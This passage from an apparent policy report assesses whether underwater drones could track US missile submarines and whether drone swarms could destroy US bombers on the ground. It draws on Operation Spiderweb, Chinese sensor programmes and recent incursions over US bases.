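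A large industrial power could conceivably build 3,500 vehicles. But the formula assumes that the sensors never miss a submarine within range and never raise a false alarm. If each vehicle checked for a submarine once a minute and gave a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, the fleet would report about 600 false contacts in 12 days, alongside at most eight real submarines. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more of the faint signals that a quiet submarine produces.

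Crewed submarines would also need a long time to find missile submarines. Stefanick considers ten US attack submarines hunting five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million km² of protected waters. He assumes that the hunters detect everything within 10 km and know which fifth of the area each boat is in. They would still need about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding any given boat and a 77 percent chance of finding all five. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five would be about 10 percent. In an area ten times as large, the same search would take about five years.

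Vehicles in a moving search would also find submarines at different times. An attacker that found one submarine on the second day and another on the eleventh would have to follow the first for nine days while looking for the rest. The smaller fleet is therefore useful only if its vehicles can trail the submarines they find.

### Following a submarine once found

To trail a submarine covertly, a vehicle must use passive sonar, which gives only the submarine's direction. The vehicle can work out the distance by moving and tracking how that direction changes, but to do so it must be more agile than the submarine and, over a long pursuit, faster. Brixey Williams (2016) lists as requirements a speed of more than 25 knots (46 km/h), to outpace submarines, and the ability to keep going without docking.

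Existing energy sources fall well short of what an underwater vehicle would need to follow a missile submarine for a whole patrol. According to Stefanick's summary, researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large vehicle with an advanced hydrogen and oxygen power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, or 560 km at 19 km/h. That is about twelve days at the lower speed and a little over one day at the higher. US missile submarines typically stay at sea for more than two months, and a crew that suspected a pursuer could speed up for about a day to exhaust its energy supply.

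Diesel engines give a longer range but are noisy and need air. A nuclear reactor, like the one in Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle Poseidon, would solve the energy problem, but a trailing vehicle would also need the elaborate quieting of a modern submarine. Stefanick expects such a vehicle to resemble an attack submarine in design and cost nearly as much over its lifetime, but to be less capable than a crewed one.

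The noise of a vehicle's own machinery drowns out the faint sounds it is listening for and lets others hear the vehicle. In *Demonstration of passive acoustic detection and tracking of unmanned underwater vehicles*, Railey (2018) followed a vehicle by its own noise and estimated its direction to within about 6 degrees on average. The maker of the Chinese UUV-300 says its noise is below 140 decibels. An old Chinese source put the noise of China's Jin-class missile submarine at 120 decibels. The two figures may not be comparable, but if they are, the vehicle could be emitting up to 100 times as much sound power as the submarine.

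The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that submarines would struggle to detect small, slow vehicles with active or passive sonar. This is plausible for a battery-powered vehicle that is drifting or moving slowly, but at those speeds it could not keep up with a submarine trying to get away.

The vehicle would also have to do all this without help. Attack submarine crews that trailed Soviet boats during the Cold War adapted to shallow water, ice and new information over months at sea. A vehicle operating far from home would need software that could cope with tides, reefs, fishing nets and changing currents. Stefanick expects autonomy to improve greatly over 20 years, but he thinks it will mature later for long missions in distant waters than for patrols near home.

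#### Passing the trail from one vehicle to another

If one vehicle cannot last a whole patrol, several could take turns following the submarine. But the submarine chooses the route, so the attacker cannot know where the next vehicle must take over and would need replacements within signaling range everywhere. Stefanick assumes that vehicles can signal each other over 10 km and spaces them 10 km apart across 10 million km² of ocean, which takes about 100,000 vehicles. Covering 30 million km² would take 300,000.

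Longer-lasting batteries would barely reduce this number, because it depends on how far the vehicles can communicate. Radio does not work over useful distances underwater, and a sound loud enough to carry 10 km would probably alert the submarine.

Communication is also a problem at the moment of attack. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a disarming strike needs information in real time. The attacker would have to get an order to every trailing vehicle at nearly the same moment, or authorise them all in advance to attack at a set time. If it authorised them in advance, it could not call them off if the crisis ended, and it would not know which vehicles had lost their submarines.

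### Waiting near ports and straits

Missile submarines are easiest to find when they leave port. An attacker who waited there could skip the ocean search and might need only dozens of vehicles. *Uncrewed and Undersea* (Sullivan 2026) describes three ways China's navy thinks about using large underwater vehicles against submarines. One is to place them at key waterways and ports to ambush passing submarines. The others are searching an area and working alongside crewed forces.

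There is a precedent for following missile submarines. In the 1980s, US attack submarines followed Soviet ones from port so successfully that Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said "we could do a body count". But the Soviet boats were much noisier than their pursuers and had to pass through waters that the United States and its allies watched. The US Navy also had 96 attack submarines in 1985, each with a crew and a nuclear reactor.

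Russia and China have no such advantage over US missile submarines, which can reach the open ocean directly. Cote thinks that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. An attacker would have to wait near the US coast, where the US can use active sonar freely, fix sensors to the seabed and send its own vehicles to look for intruders. The US Navy already escorts its missile submarines between port and where they dive.

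Each side is then searching for the other. Stefanick uses a result from search theory to compare them:

**chance that the defender finds the intruder first = defender's detection rate ÷ (defender's rate + intruder's rate)**

If the defender is four times as likely as the intruder to detect the other in any given hour, it will find the intruder first 80 percent of the time. The defender can improve its odds by adding sensors. It can also lead a missile submarine past sensors that will detect anything following it, which Cold War analysts called "delousing".

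An intruder that got through would still have to trail the submarine for the rest of its patrol. If a trail had only a 2 percent chance of breaking each day, it would have about a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 days. The chance that eight independent trails would all last that long is less than 1 percent.

Waiting near ports would be more useful to an attacker in a long war. Submarines eventually have to return for food and maintenance, and Stefanick thinks analysts underrate naval mines, which take a long time to find and clear. Mines could keep some boats from leaving or returning, but they would not affect the boats already on patrol, which a disarming strike would have to destroy.

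### Would new sensors make the ocean transparent?

All these calculations depend on detection range, so a much better sensor would change them. Sanchez, a researcher at MIT, surveyed quantum sensors, sensors in space, laser detection, advanced acoustic sensors and AI, the technologies that appear most often in the debate about "transparent oceans". An MIT summary of the study, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, describes the method as order-of-magnitude analysis, which means estimating to within about a factor of ten how well each technology could work. This is crude but enough to rule out a sensor that falls short by a factor of a thousand.

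Sanchez found that most of the technologies would not meaningfully improve detection. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that limit detection. Space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future. Only using AI to process passive sonar showed promise, though the published algorithms suggested "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary" progress. He concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

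Stefanick's figures help to explain these findings.

**Magnetic sensors.** A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and existing instruments can detect this at about 1 km. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 6 km, the range some people claim for quantum sensors, the signal is about 200 times weaker than at 1 km. Even a 6 km range would be tiny compared with the ocean, and a more sensitive instrument would be easier to fool with a decoy.

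**Lasers from space.** A satellite moves at about 7 km per second, so its laser would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine a few times as the satellite passed over. Stefanick estimates that this would take about 2 kilowatts of laser power, whereas laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. Clouds would still block the beam, and they cover between half and nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

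Satellite radar works through clouds and, under the right conditions, can detect the disturbance that a submarine's wake makes at the surface. US missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep, and in Chinese simulations either condition dramatically reduced the chance of detection, as did strong wind.

#### How much could AI help?

If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the sonar equation implies that a 6-decibel improvement from better software would double the detection range and cut the number of vehicles needed to watch the ocean from 380,000 to about 95,000. That would be a major achievement in signal processing, but the fleet would still be impossibly large. To manage with 1,000 vehicles, the attacker would need a detection radius of about 98 km. This would require a gain of about 26 decibels, or the ability to recognise a signal nearly 400 times weaker. Sound sometimes fades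 more slowly in deep water, in which case each decibel of improvement would add more range.

Stefanick reports that neural networks can outperform older methods at particular sonar tasks when they have enough training data, especially when combined with models of ocean physics. Their performance still degrades when the signal is weak compared with the noise, as it is with a quiet submarine. To train the networks, an adversary would also need many recordings of US missile submarines, which are hard to collect because the boats are quiet.

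Sanchez's assessment of AI is the part of his finding most likely to go out of date, because he relied on the unclassified literature, and a navy with a much better algorithm would not publish it. But better software could only extract information that the sensors had recorded. It would not give a vehicle more energy to continue a pursuit or let it report a contact silently.

### China's sensors and large submersibles

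China is the country most likely to prove these conclusions wrong. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that no other country is pursuing undersea autonomy at a comparable scale or speed. By 2019, more than 40 Chinese universities had 159 undersea vehicle projects between them.

Horowitz and Sullivan give these sizes and ranges for the main Chinese vehicles. Most of the ranges are manufacturers' claims or analysts' estimates.

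| Vehicle | Length | Range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSU-001 | 5 m | not public | shown in 2019 |
| UUV-300 | 11.5 m | about 830 km | exhibited in 2024 |
| AJX002 | 18–20 m | at least 1,850 km | on parade in September 2025 |
| Ultra-large type (two designs) | 40–42 m | about 5,600 km submerged, 18,500 km surfaced | in sea trials in late 2025 |

The ultra-large vehicles are the most relevant to US missile submarines. Horowitz gives their range as 18,500 km and their claimed speed as 37 km/h, and notes that the United States has no comparable programme. The biggest US vehicle, the Orca, is 26 metres long. Its programme has cost about $885 million, and the Navy had received only one prototype by 2023.

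According to Sullivan's figures, the vehicle has the longer range only on the surface, where satellites and radar can find it. Its submerged range is less than a third of that, too short to cross the Pacific from China to the US mainland. Its claimed top speed is also below the 25 knots on the 2016 list, and no vehicle could sustain its top speed over its full range. Sullivan still warns that an operational vehicle with the longer range might threaten US naval forces in the eastern Pacific and port areas on the west coast of North America.

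#### The Transparent Ocean network

China is also building a network of sensors under a strategy called "Transparent Ocean". Horowitz describes five layers:

- observatories and listening arrays on the seabed, linked by cables
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- satellites
- an AI system, the "Deep Blue Brain", to combine the data

Graham and Singer report in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared tracking data in real time during anti-submarine drills near Vladivostok in August 2025. They call this an early demonstration of a system that China plans to extend across several seas and oceans.

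Horowitz doubts that AI will make the oceans transparent, because underwater communication is difficult. He says the network is still in development, and much of the work is still research and prototypes. He is mainly concerned that the network could make it harder for US submarines to operate inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College also distinguishes between waters inside and outside the island chain in *Statement for the Record* (2026), written for the same commission. He describes China's detection systems inside the chain as layered and improving. Farther out, China has fewer sensors, few patrol aircraft and limited logistics, and he thinks its forces may struggle to combine data from different sensors in real time. None of the detection technologies he lists is likely to shift the undersea balance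 in the near term, though he thinks US advantages are eroding.

Geography is crucial for second-strike capability. In a war over Taiwan, US attack submarines would have to enter the waters that China watches most closely, but missile submarines could stay thousands of kilometres away and still reach their targets. China's undersea warfare effort is also partly defensive. Brookes (2026), the director of US naval intelligence, told the commission that China's aims include protecting its own missile submarines and controlling nearby seas.

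US commanders warn that their undersea lead could shrink. Vice Admiral Richard Seif, commander of the US submarine force, said that China was trying to narrow the US "stealth margin" and that "advantages erode if they are not maintained", according to IANS's *China closing undersea gap, US warns* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Brookes said China could pose a credible threat to the US submarine advantage in the coming years. Both men have an institutional interest in more money for submarines, but they also see intelligence that outside analysts do not. Their warnings, as reported, concern the undersea contest as a whole, and neither man is quoted as saying that China can find US missile submarines on patrol.

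### Forecasts of transparent oceans

Some analysts expect a much bigger change. Asia Times reports a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that AI and networked sensors could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from Australia's National Security College, looks ahead to the 2050s and warns in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". The Center for Maritime Strategy advises the US military to assume that vehicles will eventually be able to track its missile submarines, but says they still lack long-lasting propulsion and more sensitive sonar, among other things.

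Similar warnings have been around for at least a decade. In The Independent's *Trident*, Paul Ingram, then head of a British security think tank, said that rapid advances in underwater drones threatened to make Britain's missile submarines vulnerable. Since then, no navy has publicly shown that it can track a modern missile submarine with drones. Finabel (2026), a European military research body, still describes such submarines as operating with "near invulnerability". Drones may still gain this ability, but the record so far is a reason to check whether each new forecast explains how they would overcome the limits on range, energy and communication.

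A sensor network spanning a whole ocean would be hard to build in secret. Stefanick expects the United States to see such a system coming and to prepare jamming and decoys well in advance. A new way of analyzing data from existing satellites or seabed sensors would be more worrying. Like the breakthrough in the earlier example, it could expose many submarines at once, and other countries might not notice that anything had changed. Neither Stefanick nor Sanchez finds evidence of such a method, but Stefanick urges the United States to keep researching ocean physics so that it does not miss one.

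### How submarines can stay hidden

The US Navy would also respond as detection improved. The Columbia class will use an electric motor in place of noisy mechanical gears, which should make it quieter than the Ohio class (Defense One, 2020). Stefanick expects further quieting to help less, because a submarine that is already fainter than the sea around it gains little from becoming fainter. Good maintenance will matter more, since one worn part can make a quiet boat noisy. Against active sonar, a submarine can use coatings that absorb the pulse, or it can emit sound that partly cancels the echo.

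Decoys add false targets. A simple one plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia has advertised a more elaborate version, an uncrewed vehicle called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and lead pursuers away, with a stated range of about 1,400 km. Investigating each decoy uses a searcher's time and energy, both of which are limited on small vehicles. Generative AI could make the false sounds more convincing, though Stefanick expects only a modest improvement over recordings.

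He argues more generally that new undersea technology will help protect missile submarines before it helps hunt them. A defender can recharge its vehicles at nearby bases, connect its sensors to shore by cable and make as much noise as it likes. These advantages apply most directly to Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to home. They apply to the United States mainly around its ports, because its submarines depend on being alone and unheard in the open ocean.

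Escorts could help protect US missile submarines from underwater vehicles, but using attack submarines as escorts would leave fewer for a war in the western Pacific. Missile submarines now patrol largely independently, which leaves the Navy's roughly 50 attack submarines free for other work. If the Navy took the threat seriously enough to assign escorts, an adversary's underwater vehicles could weaken US conventional forces without ever finding a missile submarine.

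## Could drones destroy US bombers on the ground?

Drones could probably destroy US bombers on the ground. Ukraine has destroyed Russian bombers this way, and a senior US commander admits that his forces could not stop a swarm launched inside the country. On an ordinary day, losing the bombers would barely reduce US second-strike capability, since a surprise missile attack would catch most of them on the ground anyway. The loss would matter more in a crisis, when the United States might have armed its bombers in case it lost its submarines.

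### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small explosive drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, reports that the SBU prepared for 18 months, used 117 drones and aimed at five bases. The attack on one base failed because the munitions exploded on the way there.

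The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) puts the price of each drone at under $1,000, so all 117 cost less than $117,000. That total excludes the trucks, the explosives and a year and a half of secret work inside Russia, and few attackers could repeat that work as cheaply.

Estimates of the damage vary. Ukrainian government sources said the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* (2025) reports similar numbers from a senior NATO official. Air Data News reports that US officials gave Reuters lower figures. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at two bases.

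| Estimate | Aircraft hit, including those destroyed | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government sources | 41 | at least 13 |
| NATO official | 40 | at least 10–13 |
| US officials | up to 20 | about 10 |
| Janes | 14 confirmed, 8 more possible | 12 |

Other analysts often cite Janes for a count of 22 aircraft "heavily damaged or destroyed", but eight of those were only possibly damaged. The four estimates nearly agree on how many aircraft Ukraine destroyed. They differ mainly on how many it damaged, which is harder to judge because a hole in a wing, unlike a burnt-out bomber, may not be obvious in a satellite image.

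The 12 aircraft that Janes lists as destroyed were seven Tu-95 heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium bombers and a transport plane. Only the Tu-95s belonged to the intercontinental force that Russia would use against the United States.

#### How much did pilots do?

The drones were "first-person view" models, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. The pilots connected to them through Russian mobile phone networks and may have been in Ukraine. Janes thinks the drones could fly a programmed route to the target area, where pilots probably took over.

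The SBU said that when some drones lost their signal, they switched to artificial intelligence, followed a planned route and detonated on reaching "a specifically designated target". CSIS goes further, describing drones that found and struck targets independently, using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. But Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) that the pilots had reportedly chosen the targets directly.

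The drones the SBU describes seem to be semi-autonomous under the US definition, because they attacked designated targets, while those CSIS describes are autonomous. Spiderweb is strong evidence that cheap drones can destroy parked bombers, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because none of these accounts gives the number of aircraft hit by drones that no pilot was controlling.

The automation used in Spiderweb had precedents, according to CSIS. The United States built prototypes of self-guided attack drones more than 20 years ago, and some anti-ship missiles already pick out their own targets. Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council sees Spiderweb as part of a long history of raids on airfields behind enemy lines.

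### What Russia lost

Russia lost part of its bomber fleet but very little of its ability to retaliate. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, of which about 892 are on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and only 200 at bomber bases.

Even the bombers' share of Russia's nuclear force survived almost intact, because the bombers do not normally carry their nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues count about 60 bombers still in the fleet. If each could carry six cruise missiles, the low end for a Tu-95, they could carry 360, well over the roughly 200 warheads stored at their bases. Not all 60 can fly at any one time, but the number of aircraft probably did not limit Russia's nuclear force.

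Ukraine's drone attack did not touch the missiles that matter most for retaliation, and those in silos and on submarines remained ready to launch within minutes. Fabian Hoffmann writes in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (Missile Matters) that Russia probably does not expect its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war. It relies on submarines and mobile launchers instead. Podvig likewise gives bombers "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. Starchak (2025) agrees in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that the loss was not critical.

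Russia's behaviour is consistent with this. CSIS judged that the attack met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine, but saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. Podvig argues that the doctrine did not apply because the attack did not endanger Russia's ability to retaliate. An attack on a missile submarine in port would have been a more serious test, and Hoffmann thinks Moscow would see it as crossing a significant threshold.

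The bombers' conventional role suffered more. The Insider estimates that Ukraine put 12 to 14 bombers out of service, at least temporarily, or about 20 percent of the combat-ready Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s. Russia then moved most of its bombers to the Far East, which lengthened a typical Tu-95 mission against Ukraine from four or five hours to about 23. The engines reportedly have a limit of 200 hours a year, which eight or nine such missions would use up. Even so, the bombers flew more missions after the attack than before, and Russian air raids intensified.

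The move may also have made the bombers more vulnerable to a nuclear attack. Kristensen and colleagues report that satellite images show a large majority of the Tu-95s are now at a single base. That base is farther from Ukraine's drones, but one or two nuclear warheads could destroy everything there.

### Why bombers need warning

A bomber on the ground survives a nuclear attack only if:

**warning time > time to board, start the engines, take off and fly clear**

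The result depends on how ready the bomber is and on the kind of attack. These are rough figures for illustration:

| Attack | State of the bomber | Warning | Time needed | Does it escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | armed and on alert | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | yes |
| ICBMs | ordinary day | 25 minutes | hours, or days if armed first | no |
| Drones launched nearby | armed and on alert | a few minutes at most | 15 minutes | no |

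The United States stopped routinely flying bombers with nuclear weapons on board in 1968, after one crashed in Greenland. Until 1991, it still kept some armed on the ground and ready to take off within about 15 minutes. Starchak notes that constant patrols are very expensive and wear out both aircraft and crews. Keeping bombers on alert on the ground is cheaper but depends on early warning and a reliable way to send orders, and he thinks Russia lacks both. The United States has better warning satellites and radars, but they are designed to detect missiles, not small drones launched near a runway.

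Keeping bombers on alert protects them from missiles but does little against drones that arrive without warning. The United States could still disperse its bombers to more airfields or keep some in the air if a crisis gave it time to start.

#### How much retaliation depends on them

In the earlier example of a surprise attack, bombers accounted for 12 of the 460 warheads expected to arrive. If drones had destroyed every bomber beforehand, the total would have fallen by less than 3 percent.

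Now suppose the United States has armed its bombers and put them on alert, which raises their chance of surviving a missile attack from 0.1 to 0.8. With the other probabilities unchanged, the bombers deliver 96 warheads and the total rises to 544.

| Expected warheads arriving | With bombers on alert | After drones destroy all bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines survive as in the earlier example | 544 | 448 |
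| Attacker destroys all submarines | 125 | 29 |

The drones would reduce retaliation by about 18 percent if the submarines were safe. If a breakthrough had exposed the submarines, the drones would eliminate more than three quarters of the remaining retaliation. Bombers matter mainly as a backup to the submarines, and they would be most valuable in the kind of crisis in which an enemy might attack them.

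Destroying all of the bombers would be much harder than destroying some. Ukraine targeted five bases but destroyed Tu-95s at only two, four aircraft at one and three at the other. If an attacker had an independent two-in-five chance of doing serious damage at any given base, its chance of doing so at each of three bases would be only about 6 percent. One operation is too little evidence for a reliable probability, but it shows that the results of even a well-planned surprise attack can vary greatly from base to base.

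But the US fleet is small, and CSIS says roughly half of US bombers are in maintenance or otherwise unavailable at any given time. Of the 66 nuclear-capable bombers in the last detailed treaty count, perhaps 33 would be ready. Losing 12 aircraft would remove 18 percent of the nuclear-capable fleet, but 36 percent of the ready aircraft if all 12 were ready. Hoffmann thinks Ukraine probably hit the most operational part of Russia's fleet, since some of the bombers were fuelled when the drones struck.

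An attacker planning a disarming strike would also face a timing problem. If its drones struck well before its missiles, the United States would have time to alert its remaining forces. If both struck at the same time, the drones would add little on an ordinary day, when the bombers are not on alert and the missiles would destroy them anyway.

Until recently, an enemy would have needed long-range missiles or aircraft to destroy bombers at their US bases. With drones, a much weaker state, or perhaps a well-organised group, might be able to do it. Such an attacker could not disarm the United States, which would still have about 1,370 warheads deployed on ICBMs and submarines. But the president might not know whom to blame. Starchak asks how a government could identify the organiser if nobody claimed responsibility.

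### Drones over US bomber bases

#### Barksdale

Unknown operators flew drones over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where B-52 bombers are based, between 9 and 15 March 2026. A confidential briefing document that ABC News obtained described "multiple waves of 12-15 drones" and suggested that the operators might be testing the base's security.

Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana gave a much lower count after officials briefed him on 27 March. He told reporters there had been five unauthorised flights, one by a hobbyist and four of unclear origin, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. The two accounts might count differently, since one "flight" could mean a whole wave of drones, though it seems unlikely that a hobbyist flew a wave of 12.

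Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US bomber and ICBM forces, said it published its *FACT CHECK* to correct inaccurate reporting. It confirmed "several unauthorized drone incursions" that varied in length and number of drones, but gave no total. It also said that operations had continued unabated. DroneXL had found no report of an arrest or an identified operator when it last checked in April.

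None of these accounts describes an armed drone or a damaged aircraft. The flights show that someone could repeatedly fly drones into restricted airspace over a nuclear bomber base and remain publicly unidentified for weeks, but not that the same person could have destroyed the bombers. Barksdale was not the only case. TWZ's *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home* reports that the head of US Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, told senators of another incursion a month earlier, at a base he did not name.

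#### Fairford

In early October 2026, the United States withdrew 12 B-1 bombers from RAF Fairford, an air base in England, a week after police arrested several men there on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts (Herbst-Bayliss 2026, *US removes B-1 bombers from UK base amid security concerns*). The PBS report *Suspected Iranian drone plot pushed U.S. to evacuate bombers* (Schifrin 2026) described a related arrest.

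US officials gave different explanations for why the B-1 bombers left RAF Fairford in Britain. Some said the bombers left because Iran's Revolutionary Guards might have ordered an attack, according to The Irish Times' *Iranian drone threat prompted withdrawal of US aircraft from British airbase* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio declined to connect the departure with the suspected plot. President Trump then said the aircraft had moved because of additional threats, according to Euronews' *Trump says US moved bombers from RAF Fairford after additional threats* (2026). i24NEWS's *US pulls B-1 bombers from RAF Fairford* (2026) says the suspected drone attack was meant to kill American personnel, so the bombers may not have been the main target.

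The B-1s' withdrawal from Fairford did not affect second-strike capability, because the United States ended the B-1's nuclear mission in 1994, as Forces News notes. But it shows that intelligence can provide warning that radar cannot, and that a credible threat may be enough to drive bombers from a useful base. The B-1s had spent seven months there supporting strikes on Iran. In November, Air Data News reported that the United States had also moved refuelling tankers from another British base because of an Iranian threat. Nuclear bombers need tankers for many long missions, so an attacker could reduce the bombers' reach by attacking or threatening the tankers instead.

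#### Northern Command's answer

At a symposium in August 2026, a questioner asked Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, Northern Command's deputy commander, whether the continent's air defence command had the sensors, authority and decision speed to respond to a swarm of cheap drones launched inside or near the United States. He said "No", according to 256 Today's *'We are ill-equipped'*.

DefenseScoop's *Top Northcom general adds to drumbeat of warnings about weak drone defenses* reports that Jarrard called detection the biggest problem. He said that whether the military had any sensors or weapons to use would depend on where the swarm attacked. The Pentagon was seeking a record $21 billion for drone defences and related equipment at the time, so its officers had a reason to stress the danger. Still, commanders seldom admit in public that they could not stop an attack on their own country.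 DroneXL reports that an unnamed US Strategic Command official called Spiderweb "utterly eye-opening" for the United States.

### What would more autonomy change?

Autonomy would help an attack like Spiderweb more by making it harder to stop than by making its targets easier to find. Parked bombers are large, distinctive and still, so software can recognise them far more easily than it can find a submarine or a mobile launcher.

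The biggest change from autonomy would be resistance to jamming. Suppose a base could jam the control links of 80 out of 100 piloted drones, so that only 20 reached their targets. If the drones could finish the attack without a link, jamming the links would stop none of them, and the base would have to shoot them down, block them or mislead their sensors. Jam-resistant control links are another way around jamming, and DroneXL reports that the leaked briefing described the drones over Barksdale as having them.

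Autonomy would also let a smaller team attack with more drones at once. A pilot can steer only one first-person-view drone at a time, so 117 drones arriving together would require 117 pilots or software that does most of the pilots' work. Without such software, a small team would have to attack in waves, giving the defenders time to react after the first wave.

Drones that needed neither a pilot nor a mobile network could also start from farther away. The area police would have to watch grows with the square of the distance, from about 314 square kilometres for launches within 10 km of a base to about 31,400 for launches within 100 km. Altman warns in *U.S. Not Prepared To Handle Drone Attack From Inside Homeland* (2026) that longer-range drones launched inside the country would be even harder to defend against.

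Software that recognises aircraft by sight can also make mistakes that a pilot would not. Decoy aircraft could draw some drones away, and covers could hide the shapes the software recognises. The Insider mentions that Russia had laid car tyres across some of its bombers, which evidently did not protect them. But if pilots guided most of the drones, the tyres' failure is weak evidence of how well such measures work against software.

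### Protecting the bombers

Drones and nuclear missiles mostly call for different protection. Of the four main measures, only dispersal can help much against both.

| Measure | Against drones launched nearby | Against nuclear missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Nets and shelters | useful if they cover the whole aircraft | little use near the explosion |
| Dispersal | useful if the attacker cannot predict the airfields | useful, because the attacker needs more warheads |
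| Alert | little use without warning | essential |
| Counter-drone systems | useful if already in place | no use |

#### Shelters

Russia had discussed shelters since 2022 but had built none for its bombers by the time of Spiderweb. Podvig says New START allowed hangars, although some people on social media blamed the treaty for their absence. Starchak says Russia lacked them because hangars slow take-off and tie aircraft to the airfields that have them, and because its defence industry is slow to start making anything new. Starchak adds that Russian planners assumed nobody would attack nuclear bombers for fear of nuclear retaliation. Spiderweb proved that assumption wrong, and the United States would be unwise to rely on it.

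Altman writes that US officials long doubted hardened shelters were worth the money. Bombers are harder to shelter because they are so big (a B-52's wingspan is about 56 metres), but they are also extremely expensive. A shelter with an assumed cost of $50 million, protecting a new B-21 worth about $700 million, would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of losing the aircraft by about 7 percentage points over the shelter's lifetime. The case for protecting the B-52 and B-2 may be stronger, because neither is in production and the Air Force could not buy a replacement.

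Nets and cables are cheaper than hardened shelters, and may stop a small drone or set off its warhead at a safer distance. In February 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance encouraging bases to use them. In September, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the Pentagon was "hardening every installation on American soil" (Turse 2026, *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases*). But valuable aircraft were still sitting in the open the following month (Trevithick 2026, *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters*).

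#### Dispersal

Dispersal helps most when an attacker has to choose its targets in advance. Suppose the United States spreads 30 ready bombers evenly across 15 airfields, and an attacker has secretly placed drones near three of them. The attacker could reach six bombers. If the bombers had stayed at three bases the attacker knew about, it could have reached all 30.

Heavy bombers need long runways, however. According to Starchak, only about a quarter of Russia's roughly 100 military airfields have runways long enough for its heavy bombers, and only four were suitable as permanent bases. The United States has many more long runways, including civilian ones, but bombers also need fuel, maintenance and guards. Spreading nuclear-armed bombers across civilian airports would create risks, because nuclear weapons need especially careful protection. Each new airfield would also need defences against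 drones.

#### Counter-drone systems

The United States already has weapons that can shoot down small drones. CSIS gives the example of the Coyote interceptor. The Army bought 690 of them in fiscal year 2025 at $130,000 each. Stopping 117 drones with one Coyote each would cost about $15 million. That is a small fraction of the price of a bomber, even though a Coyote costs at least 130 times as much as a Spiderweb drone, a ratio that critics of such interceptors often stress.

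The defence also would not have to be perfect. Ukraine used about ten drones for every aircraft it destroyed. If a base shot down 90 percent of the drones in an attack of similar size, about 12 would get through, enough to destroy about one aircraft at that rate. Losing one aircraft would be expensive but would not seriously weaken US second-strike capability.

The harder task is to have enough sensors, interceptors and trained crews at every important base before an attack. Northern Command can send "fly-away kits" to bases that need help, and it sent one after the incursions at Barksdale. Altman points out that a base has to request a kit and wait for delivery, so without advance intelligence the kit would arrive too late for an attack like Spiderweb. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force has spent at least hundreds of millions of dollars on equipment, but has shipped much of it to the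 Middle East for the war with Iran.

#### Legal authority

Defenders at even a well-equipped base may hesitate to shoot at drones, because falling debris or a stray interceptor could hit a house or an airliner. Civilian aircraft share the airspace above Barksdale, for example. CSIS says that defending domestic bases requires new legal powers and coordination between the military, the Department of Homeland Security, the aviation authorities and local governments.

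Some of those powers now exist. DroneXL (2026) lists federal funding, an FBI training school and new authority for police to act against drones among the measures taken since Congress passed the fiscal 2026 defence bill in December 2025. The Pentagon's task force has also given base commanders wider authority to defeat drones around their bases. But DefenseScoop reports that earlier in 2026, federal agencies twice failed to coordinate the use of a new anti-drone laser in Texas and had to close airspace temporarily.

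Police may have a better chance than the bases of stopping an attack, because they could find a truck before it launched its drones. Jarrard wants the military and local police to share sensor data, as federal and local authorities did for the 2026 World Cup. This would help most against attackers who have to launch from nearby. If attackers could launch autonomous drones from 100 km away, police would have far more ground to search, and the bombers would depend more on the base's shelters and defences.

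## Could autonomous weapons disable missile silos or the nuclear command system?

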